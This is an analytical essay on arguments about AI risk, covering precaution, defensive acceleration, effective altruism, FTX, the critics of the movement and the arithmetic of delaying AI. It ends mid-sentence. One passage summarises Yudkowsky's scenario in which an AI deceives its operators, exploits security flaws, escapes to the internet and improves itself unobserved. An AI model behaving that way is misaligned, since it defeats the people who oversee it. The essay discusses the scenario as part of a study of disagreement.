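Leaded petrol is the opposite case. In 1924 five workers died after exposure to the additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that car exhausts would slowly poison the public. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. The United States began to phase lead out of petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans then living by a combined 824 million points.

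The claim that early fears about new technology are usually wrong is an impression, because nobody has a complete list of those fears. Even an accurate count would be a poor guide to how much precaution is warranted, because one justified fear can matter more than many unfounded ones.

Good evidence supports the premise that regulation can favor incumbents. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used by 15%. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its competitors. Andreessen suspects large AI companies of seeking rules that serve them and burden their rivals, which is known as regulatory capture.

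But a rule can help an incumbent and still be right. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, at first resisted limits on them. It supported an international agreement in 1986, partly because it expected to profit from selling substitutes, and the agreement worked.

The history of biological weapons gives some support to the premise that rivals will not wait. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, but gained no obvious advantage from doing so. In 1979 anthrax escaped from one of its laboratories and killed more than 60 of its own people in Sverdlovsk, in the worst known accident involving such weapons. Whether the same would be true of AI depends on how much power the leading country would gain, and on whether it could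 control what it had built.

### The burden of proof

In *The Proactionary Principle*, More turned objections to precaution into a rule for making decisions. He drew on a 2004 summit whose participants had criticised the precautionary principle for favouring the status quo. More complained that the principle's supporters imagine the worst a new technology could do, assume that doing without it is harmless, and neglect natural dangers such as infection and famine. He thought decision-makers should count the benefits lost through a restriction as carefully as the harm it prevents.

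The precautionary principle has no single agreed wording, which makes the comparison less simple than either side suggests. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), a revised version of More's text, quotes two influential statements of it:

| Statement | When it applies | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration | Threats of serious or irreversible damage | Not specified, but scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
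| Wingspread Declaration | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Whoever wants to go ahead |
| Proactionary Principle | Harm that is both severe and significantly probable | Whoever wants to restrict the activity |

Unlike Wingspread's rule, More's allows a product to be sold when nobody knows whether it is dangerous. His rule differs less from Rio's, which also takes account of costs and does not require inventors to prove that their products are safe. Even so, More rejected every version of the precautionary principle as biased against progress.

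Kelsey's decision shows what the Wingspread rule can achieve. American law already required drug companies to show that their drugs were safe, so she could refuse thalidomide without knowing what was wrong with it. One of her main worries was nerve damage in adults, and she learned about the birth defects only later. Under More's rule, she would have had to show a significant probability of severe harm, which she could not have done in 1960.

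Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's chief medical adviser, applied a rule close to More's to leaded petrol. He promised that manufacturers would stop adding lead if anyone proved that it endangered the public. For decades the industry paid for most of the research into the question, so the people best placed to find that proof worked for companies that would lose money if they found it. More wanted disinterested experts and open procedures, which would have helped, but he did not explain who would pay for studies before anyone had shown a reason to worry.

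Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that how much evidence people demand tends to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies that extract fossil fuels benefit from starting early and do not bear the full cost of contamination, while people who drink the local water benefit from waiting. A University of East Anglia article on the philosopher Rupert Read's work would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to take greater risks. Its example is banks selling exotic financial products, which in 2008 caused losses far beyond their buyers.

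More accepted some safeguards. He preferred industry standards, self-regulation and published scorecards to government bans, and he worried that a global regulator would impose the strictest country's policy on everyone. His principle would also require officials to reconsider each restriction after some years.

More's principle is hard to apply to human extinction. He gave priority to immediate and well-established threats, which would put a speculative danger from AI near the bottom. But he also gave priority to irreversible harms, and extinction is irreversible. He did not say how probable a harm must be to count as "significant", so a reader who thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone could use the same text to support or oppose a restriction.

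### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin accepted the case for progress but favoured speeding up inventions that make it easier to protect people, rather than those that make it easier to attack them. He called this view d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It builds on effective altruists' older idea of differential technology development.

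Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines against pandemics, software that resists hackers, and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He also praised user-written notes on social media that appear only when people who usually disagree agree that they are helpful. Such defences can reduce the need for coercion. If ventilation stops a virus from spreading, for instance, a government has less reason to close schools. Buterin had already acted on part of this view in 2021, when he used a windfall of cryptocurrency to set up Balvi, a fund for open-source work on Covid and other airborne diseases.

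He treated AI as a special case because it could become a new kind of mind, more capable than its makers. He feared human extinction, and also that a handful of people could use AI to watch and control a whole country. When he asked his followers whether they would prefer a monopoly on a dangerous technology or a ten-year delay, large majorities chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a representative sample, but many of them like technology and distrust governments, which makes the result more surprising.

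80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, noted that the essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who feared it. The essay's breadth partly explains this, since few people object to vaccines or secure software. There is less agreement about what to do when defence is not enough. In a follow-up, Buterin proposed making AI developers, deployers and users legally liable for harm. He also suggested a mechanism in industrial AI hardware for a global "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90–99%, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025). A pause on that scale would need some central authority, which is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of decentralisation.

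Attack and defence are also hard to separate. For example, a program that finds security flaws helps both the engineers who repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Buterin admitted that some technologies serve both purposes, but replied that a principle can be useful even when its boundaries are unclear. A more serious problem is that the successes he cited, such as clean air and the ozone layer, all involve damage that people survived long enough to repair. He gave this reason himself for treating AI differently.

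### Where Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree

Andreessen and Yudkowsky each explained their views on AI on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) compared the two men's arguments as part of a study of nearly 500 episodes. They used two language models to independently break each guest's argument into premises, and a third to resolve the differences. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and value judgements. In the revised version of the study, two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation.

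The researchers then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and used the models to find premises that could not both be true. They also used the models to judge whether each conflict would disappear if the two speakers settled an earlier one. A conflict that did not depend on any other counted as a root of the disagreement. On extinction risk, the researchers compared 9,182 pairs and found real disagreement in 7,526.

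Truong and colleagues found four conflicts between Andreessen and Yudkowsky, two of which were at the root of their disagreement. The first is whether arguments for extinction risk can be tested. Andreessen said they make no testable predictions, and that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events in which an AI system learns to deceive its operators, finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. The second is whether such a story makes sense. Andreessen saw a contradiction in imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a blindly followed rule could derail it.

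The other two conflicts, about what counts as science and how likely a catastrophe is, followed from these two. None of the four was about values. Andreessen and Yudkowsky may well have different values, but they could have reached opposite conclusions even if they had the same ones.

Andreessen and Yudkowsky are each partly right about testability. Researchers can test whether a model deceives people or escapes from a restricted computer, so Yudkowsky's argument is not pure speculation. But they cannot safely test its final step, and demonstrating the earlier steps would not prove that extinction follows. Andreessen's charge of contradiction is weaker, because ability does not guarantee good aims. A brilliant accountant can commit fraud, and a capable machine could likewise be very good at pursuing a badly specified goal.

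The comparison is limited because Yudkowsky was speaking in a separate interview, not answering Andreessen, and because the models matched a general criticism with one detailed scenario. The study also analyses what people said, which may not be why they believe it. Across all the interviews, speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic, which could reflect their knowledge, their interests or the kind of person who joins the industry.

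By demanding extraordinary proof, Andreessen puts the burden of proof where More does. Someone who thinks AI companies should first show that their systems are safe would see the same lack of evidence as a reason to wait.

### Stagnation, China and loss of control

In a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", Andreessen had set out what he wanted governments to do. He thought the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it. He wanted large companies to be free to build AI as fast as they could, but without rules that protected them from start-ups, and he wanted anyone to be free to publish and use open-source models. To deal with misuse, he trusted existing criminal law and better defences, which government and industry would build together using AI. This fully counts as a safety attitude, but the harms he put first were stagnation, Chinese dominance and control of AI by a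 few firms or officials.

Techno-optimists rank loss of control over AI near the bottom of their list of risks, but for different reasons. Andreessen thinks it will not happen, because machines are not alive and do not want anything. Verdon and his co-authors wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biology as the basis of intelligence, so they would be less troubled if machines replaced people. Evidence that an AI system had evaded human control might change Andreessen's ranking, but it would matter much less to someone who shared Verdon's view.

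The fear of foreign rivals also conflicts with the fear of concentrated control. A government that sees AI as a race against China has reasons to favour its largest companies and keep their best models secret, while Andreessen wants start-ups and open models to compete with those companies. Buterin saw a similar difficulty in e/acc's enthusiasm for American weapons, which he thought made sense only for people who expect the United States to remain the strongest power and to behave well.

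## Effective altruism, longtermism and the dangers they single out

Effective altruists originally focused on finding the charities that do most for the world's poorest people, but many now rank losing control of AI as the greatest danger. Andreessen ranks it near the bottom of his list.

### Two views that people often confuse

Effective altruism (EA) is a method of deciding how to do the most good, and it doesn't specify a cause. *The sad decline of effective altruism*, an essay by a disappointed early supporter, traces the movement to the ideas that people living comfortably in rich countries ought to give money to the poorest, and that the best charities are so much more cost-effective than the worst that choosing well matters as much as giving.

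The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill acted on both ideas in 2009 by founding Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists say that effects on the far future should usually decide what we do today. A donor who buys only malaria nets because the evidence for them is good can be an effective altruist without being a longtermist. An official who insists on burying nuclear waste safely for the next 10,000 years cares about the distant future but may not be an effective altruist, since they may never have compared the cost with other uses of the money.

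Critics of longtermism often mean its strong version. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) define longtermism as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, campaigns against harmful uses of automated systems. They accept that future people matter but object to the calculations built on that claim.

### From malaria nets to AI

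Effective altruists compare causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours popularised a version in which the three factors multiply together:

*good done per extra dollar* = (*good done* ÷ *% of problem solved*) × (*% of problem solved* ÷ *% increase in resources*) × (*% increase in resources* ÷ *extra dollar*)

The first factor is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. When the three are multiplied, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good that an extra dollar does.

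Effective altruists turned their attention to AI largely because it was neglected. Rich countries gave about $160 billion in official aid in 2020, while 80,000 Hours estimated that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe spent about $50 million that year. An extra $10 million would have increased the aid budget by 0.006% and the AI budget by 20%, a percentage increase more than 3,000 times as large. The money could therefore do more good in AI safety even if AI safety were a thousand times less tractable than poverty, provided that solving it would do at least as much good as solving poverty.

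The evidence for each factor can be very uneven, which weakens this method. Researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials, but nobody can run a trial on preventing human extinction, so the tractability of AI safety is largely a guess. A problem may also be neglected because most people who looked at it decided it was imaginary or hopeless.

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* argues that the movement deceived people by attracting them with the cause of global poverty and then turning them towards AI. The formula suggests a more innocent explanation for the shift, since anyone who took it seriously had to be willing to change causes. Many effective altruists also kept funding global health.

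A cause becomes less neglected as it attracts funding. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the movement, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill urged effective altruists to look beyond traditional AI safety to more neglected questions, such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety.

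### The argument for putting extinction first

Longtermism starts from the premise that a life matters equally whenever it is lived. Many philosophers reply that this is true of everyone who will exist, but that nobody is worse off for never having been conceived. On their view, extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would add nothing to the harm. But if never existing can't be bad for anyone, it is harder to explain why parents should avoid conceiving a child who would live in constant agony.

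The next premise is that future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the belief that extinction is likely. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If the risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is five when *r* is one in six. If people removed all of this century's risk, the expected number would rise to 1/*r*, or six. The gain is one century whatever the value of *r*, which is well worth having but not astronomical. For an astronomical gain, longtermists have to assume that the risk will fall sharply once humanity gets through a dangerous period. Ord does expect this, but the assumption needs its own defence. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect people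 from an asteroid much better than from a hostile AI.

The longtermist argument also requires a substantial risk that people can reduce. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Loi and colleagues object that such numbers are personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the frequencies observed in repeated coin flips. Governments often have to act on personal judgements, such as estimates of the chance of a war. But these two groups of careful forecasters differed about eightfold, which is a good reason not to base a conclusion on any one figure.

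Loi and colleagues also suggest that longtermists neglect dangers that are hard to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone. A longtermist could accept this objection and change only which projects to fund.

The last premise is that people should choose the action with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion spent on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. Every $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives on their most restrictive estimate of the number of future people, 100 trillion, and a trillion lives on their main estimate. By comparison, malaria nets save roughly one life for every few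 thousand dollars.

Critics call this sort of reasoning fanatical because a large enough imagined future can outweigh any present concern, however improbable that future is. Loi and colleagues add that it leaves no room for rights, which a larger benefit elsewhere is not enough to override. Greaves and MacAskill themselves took the worry about tiny probabilities seriously.

People can have good reason to fear AI without accepting longtermism, however. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future. Much of the practical disagreement therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is and whether anyone can prevent it.

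### How the worry reached AI companies

The fear of AI spread partly through blogs. *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) describes how the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer thinking, grew from the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006–07 into a set of institutions that influence AI. Yudkowsky wrote for that blog and founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. The rationalists and effective altruists were separate groups with many members in common.

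Some of their readers were rich. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky's essays and later funded research on existential risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, became the main funders of Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites the grant as an example of EA's influence on the industry. OpenAI did not urgently need the money, since its founders had already announced $1 billion in pledges. Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, through which it hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Karnofsky joined the board and stayed until 2021.

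Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties connected to the grant. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, and they married that year.

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a round of $580 million, of which about $500 million came from his companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy.

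Anthropic's leaders play down their connection to effective altruism (EA). *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has insisted he is not a member of the movement, and quotes Daniela Amodei saying in a 2025 interview, "I don't identify with that terminology". Amanda Askell, an early employee who works on Claude's character, said EA was "not a theme of the organization". Daniela Amodei later gave a warmer answer, comparing her position to that of someone who shares some of a political ideology without being affiliated with it.

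That later answer fits the record better. The Amodeis gave to GiveWell in their twenties, and Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth. Anthropic's leaders had good reasons to avoid the effective altruist label after Bankman-Fried's conviction. But a founder's ideology consists of beliefs rather than membership, so neither the denials nor the friendships show how far EA ideas influence the company. Some effective altruists think Anthropic releases models recklessly fast.

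### Bankman-Fried's bet

FTX is the hardest case for effective altruists, because its founder, Bankman-Fried, claimed to be acting on their principles. Torres (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried, then a student, in 2012 and became his moral adviser. MacAskill encouraged him to take a well-paid job and donate much of the income, which effective altruists call earning to give. Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017, and FTX in 2019.

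Most people are cautious with money because a second million would improve their lives less than the first. Bankman-Fried thought donors should be much less cautious. The ten-thousandth malaria net protects a child about as well as the first, so a donor with twice the money can do about twice as much good. In 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he valued money in a way that was "closer to linear", which made him nearly neutral about risk.

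In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him on a podcast about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance that it all disappears. Would he play, and keep playing double or nothing? Bankman-Fried added some caveats about how the hypothetical worked, but said yes. Cowen asked whether this would not end in nothing at all, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might end in an "enormously valuable existence". The arithmetic looks like this, counting the world at the start as 1:

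| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Value if it survives | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 13.3% | 8 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12%, or 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in about 706,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

The average rises by 2% with every round, so a player who cares only about the average never has a reason to stop. But that average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous prize, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything eventually. A player who wanted steady growth at these odds would stake only 2% of their fortune each round.

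Bankman-Fried's argument works best for a small donor, whose losses hardly affect the total that charities receive. By 2022 he was one of EA's largest funders, so his losses could ruin projects across the movement. Much of the money he was risking belonged to FTX's customers.

FTX had let Alameda borrow customers' deposits almost without limit. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and FTX filed for bankruptcy. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

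### Did the ideology license the fraud?

Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and pleaded guilty, gave the best evidence that Bankman-Fried's beliefs contributed to his crimes. She testified that he thought rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" could not be well justified within utilitarianism, and that the only moral rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most good. He had also told her that he would flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails if heads would make it more than twice as good. Ellison was hoping for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he had told Cowen in public.

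There is also a good case that Bankman-Fried's fraud was ordinary fraud and not a product of EA. Alex Mashinsky, who founded the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, misled his customers in the same period without EA's influence, and received a 12-year sentence. Shortly after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried appeared to agree with a Vox reporter that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. MacAskill had warned in *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, that calculations which justify harming people for a good end are almost never correct in practice.

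Effective altruists did little to enforce that norm. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former Alameda employees had warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried's conduct years earlier. Those leaders kept working with him, and MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to projects by September 2022.

The Celsius case shows that a cryptocurrency founder didn't need EA to deceive customers. Bankman-Fried's beliefs do more to explain the size of his bets, and why he saw no moral rule against making them, than to explain his deception. His version of utilitarianism left out the warnings that MacAskill and others attached to the theory, so it deserves more of the blame than EA in general. The movement's leaders are to blame, however, for trusting him after people who had worked with him advised against it.

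FTX also had a very lopsided attitude to safety. Bankman-Fried may have worried sincerely about extinction, and he paid for work on pandemics and dangerous AI, but his own company lacked reliable accounts, which put its customers in obvious danger. John Ray, who took over during the bankruptcy and had earlier handled what was left of Enron, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

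### The AI safety community and its critics

In "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people who worry about AI form and spread their beliefs. They examined four activities that they argue reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A student might read about extinction on a forum, get advice from 80,000 Hours, win an essay prize and then join an AI company where colleagues have followed the same path. Ahmed and colleagues found that members of this community had spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and had brought its moral convictions with them.

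This is hiring for values across a whole field, and it helps explain why researchers at rival companies came to fear the same things. Those fears could still be well founded. Cardiologists also share journals, conferences and funders, and heart disease is real. But a close community risks leaving shared mistakes unchallenged, and effective altruists are fairly alike. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 68.8% were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left, and the average age was about 32. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety researchers have taken up a wider range of approaches in response to such criticism.

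In 2024, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, because they rank people by intelligence and hope to create superior beings. On this account, believers see advanced AI as both the way to utopia and a possible apocalypse, and their fear of the apocalypse makes them want to build the AI first.

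Some of the history is sound. The same people, including Yudkowsky, took part in several of these movements. In 2023 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of longtermism's main influences, apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996.

But the label groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI development and Andreessen wants to speed it up, while many effective altruists mainly buy malaria nets. Ozy Brennan made this criticism in Asterisk magazine, and the sociologist James Hughes objected that Gebru and Torres ignored transhumanism's left-wing traditions. Even an accurate account of where a belief came from would not show that it is false.

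Gebru and Torres also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a tool with a defined purpose, such as a program that reads X-rays, but they cannot test a general system for every use people might find. This is a serious reason to prefer narrower systems, and many people who fear extinction would agree.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

Gebru, Loi and others argue that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination in hiring or policing. Loi and colleagues add that the focus on extinction suits companies, because a company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if everyone dies. That may explain why a company would sponsor research on distant risks, but not why it would support rules that would delay its own products.

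*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides the best measurement of research attention. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted research on misalignment, misuse and loss of control as safety, and research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics.

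| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Share of all papers in 2025 | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Rely on automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Safety research grew greatly, but ethics research kept roughly the same share of a growing total, so the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled. If safety had crowded out ethics in the strict sense, ethics research should have shrunk. That may have happened in part, because the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the machine-learning and language conferences, where most safety research appears. Ethics research might also have grown faster if safety had not attracted so many researchers, which a count of papers can't rule out.

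None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities, partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. But only three of the 254 papers that focused on race used the vocabulary of safety to describe racial harm, and that count did not depend on how the researchers had classified the papers.

The figures also fit poorly with the theory that concern about extinction has taken over safety research. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacking models to find their weaknesses, and training them to behave well made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, had control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk as their main topic. Safety researchers have neglected harm to people, but most of them were publishing technical work on present models.

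Companies' rules provide stronger evidence for the charge. Silva notes that their safety frameworks mostly require action when a model could help with biological or cyber attacks, or escape control. Most have no such requirement for racial discrimination, although those of the chip maker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere do cover discriminatory harm. The frameworks show which harms can hold up a release under them, but the omission does not prove that a company ignores discrimination, since other policies and laws may deal with it.

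Public concern about existential risk doesn't seem to displace concern about immediate harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is little evidence about funding, because a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both.

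### Attacks from both sides in 2026

In September 2026, after several leading figures in AI had called for slower development, the Trump administration made EA a political target. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under-secretary, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". According to Forlini, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission.

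Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House that month. Its author, a political adviser to Trump, wrote that EA puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named the Amodeis and Karnofsky as parts of "the Anthropic knot". The family and professional ties were real. "Foreigners over citizens" is a hostile description of a principle most effective altruists would defend, that a person's nationality doesn't change how much their suffering matters.

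The attack relied on association, because Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slowing down, and not all of them belong to the movement. It did little to reassure the public. A Politico poll that Forlini cites found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

Other critics think effective altruists are too friendly with AI companies to restrain them. In November, Connor Williams argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement had grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI. Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its sale of shares to bring the movement billions of dollars. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticizes the movement for increasingly giving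 its money to other effective altruists, and notes that Manifund, a fundraising body, has hired Ellison.

The conflict of interest is plausible even if everyone is sincere. If Anthropic's founders and employees give away their shares, the organisations that receive the money will have a reason to want the company to prosper, and their staff may hope to work there. A researcher at one of these organisations could still criticise Anthropic, but would take a larger personal risk than an outsider. MacAskill had already described a related caution in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, writing that much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX.

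In 2017, Open Philanthropy funded a partnership with OpenAI because it expected to achieve more from inside the organization. The partnership gave Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, a seat on OpenAI's board. Within four years, Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI, partly because they thought it was putting speed ahead of safety, and started Anthropic, a competitor.

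## How much risk would justify a year's delay

Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is, how much good it would do and how much a delay would help, and still disagree about whether to wait, because they differ on whose lives to count. Yet people who disagree about how fast to develop AI, as Amodei and OpenAI did, often suspect each other of getting the facts wrong.

### Counting people now alive

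Suppose a company could release an AI system that would cure many diseases but might also kill everyone. If the company waited a year, its engineers could make the system safer, but people would go on dying of diseases it could have cured. The delay would save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh those deaths.

*All countries*, a table of United Nations data from the French demographic institute INED, gives a world population of 8.30 billion and 7.7 deaths a year per 1,000 people, or about 64 million deaths a year. Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2025) gives a similar figure of 63.14 million for 2025.

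If AI would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths, a year's delay costs *f* × 64 million lives. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, it saves an expected *d* × 8.3 billion lives. The two are equal when:

*d* = *f* × (64 million ÷ 8.3 billion) = *f* × 0.77%

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would result in 32 million more deaths, so it is justified only if it cuts the risk by at least 0.39 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.61%. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.08 points is enough. By this calculation, Andreessen's claim that slowing AI kills people is right only if the delay cuts the risk by less than the break-even amount.

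The calculation assumes that a catastrophe would kill everybody and that the delay has no other effects. Cures would take years to reach most patients, but a year's delay would push back the whole schedule, so about as many people would die because of it. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the system kills everyone and so cures nobody. If that chance is 10%, the expected number of deaths from waiting falls by a tenth.

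The assumption that every death counts equally is more debatable. Most people who die in any year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another ten years, and the average person has 40 years left, then counting years of life instead of lives reduces the break-even cut in risk to a quarter of its size. But if AI could also reverse ageing, an 80-year-old might lose as many years as a child, and counting lives would be right.

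### Counting future generations

Suppose everyone agrees that AI would prevent half of all deaths, and that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%. The delay would save an expected 8.3 million people now alive, but around 30 million people whom AI would have saved would die during that year. Someone who counts only the living should therefore want the company to release the system now. Someone who also counts people not yet born may want it to wait.

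The best-known argument for waiting is in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and assumed that each could support ten billion people. On those figures, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although this argument seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes about a billionth of what the future could contain, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. The 0.1-point cut in the example would justify waiting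 a million years.

The result depends on humanity having a very long future. If humanity could expect only five more centuries, as in Thorstad's scenario, a year's delay would lose roughly a five-hundredth of the future, and the break-even cut in risk would rise to about 0.2 percentage points. Then even someone who counts every future person should oppose the delay in the example.

### Bostrom's calculation for the living

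Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive must weigh the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age. He worked out the consequences in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will eventually die of the disease.

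In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching, so they don't mean people should accept a 97% risk if waiting could lower it.

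Bostrom then allowed for waiting. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after it. If safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fraction *g* each year, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best time to wait is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others:

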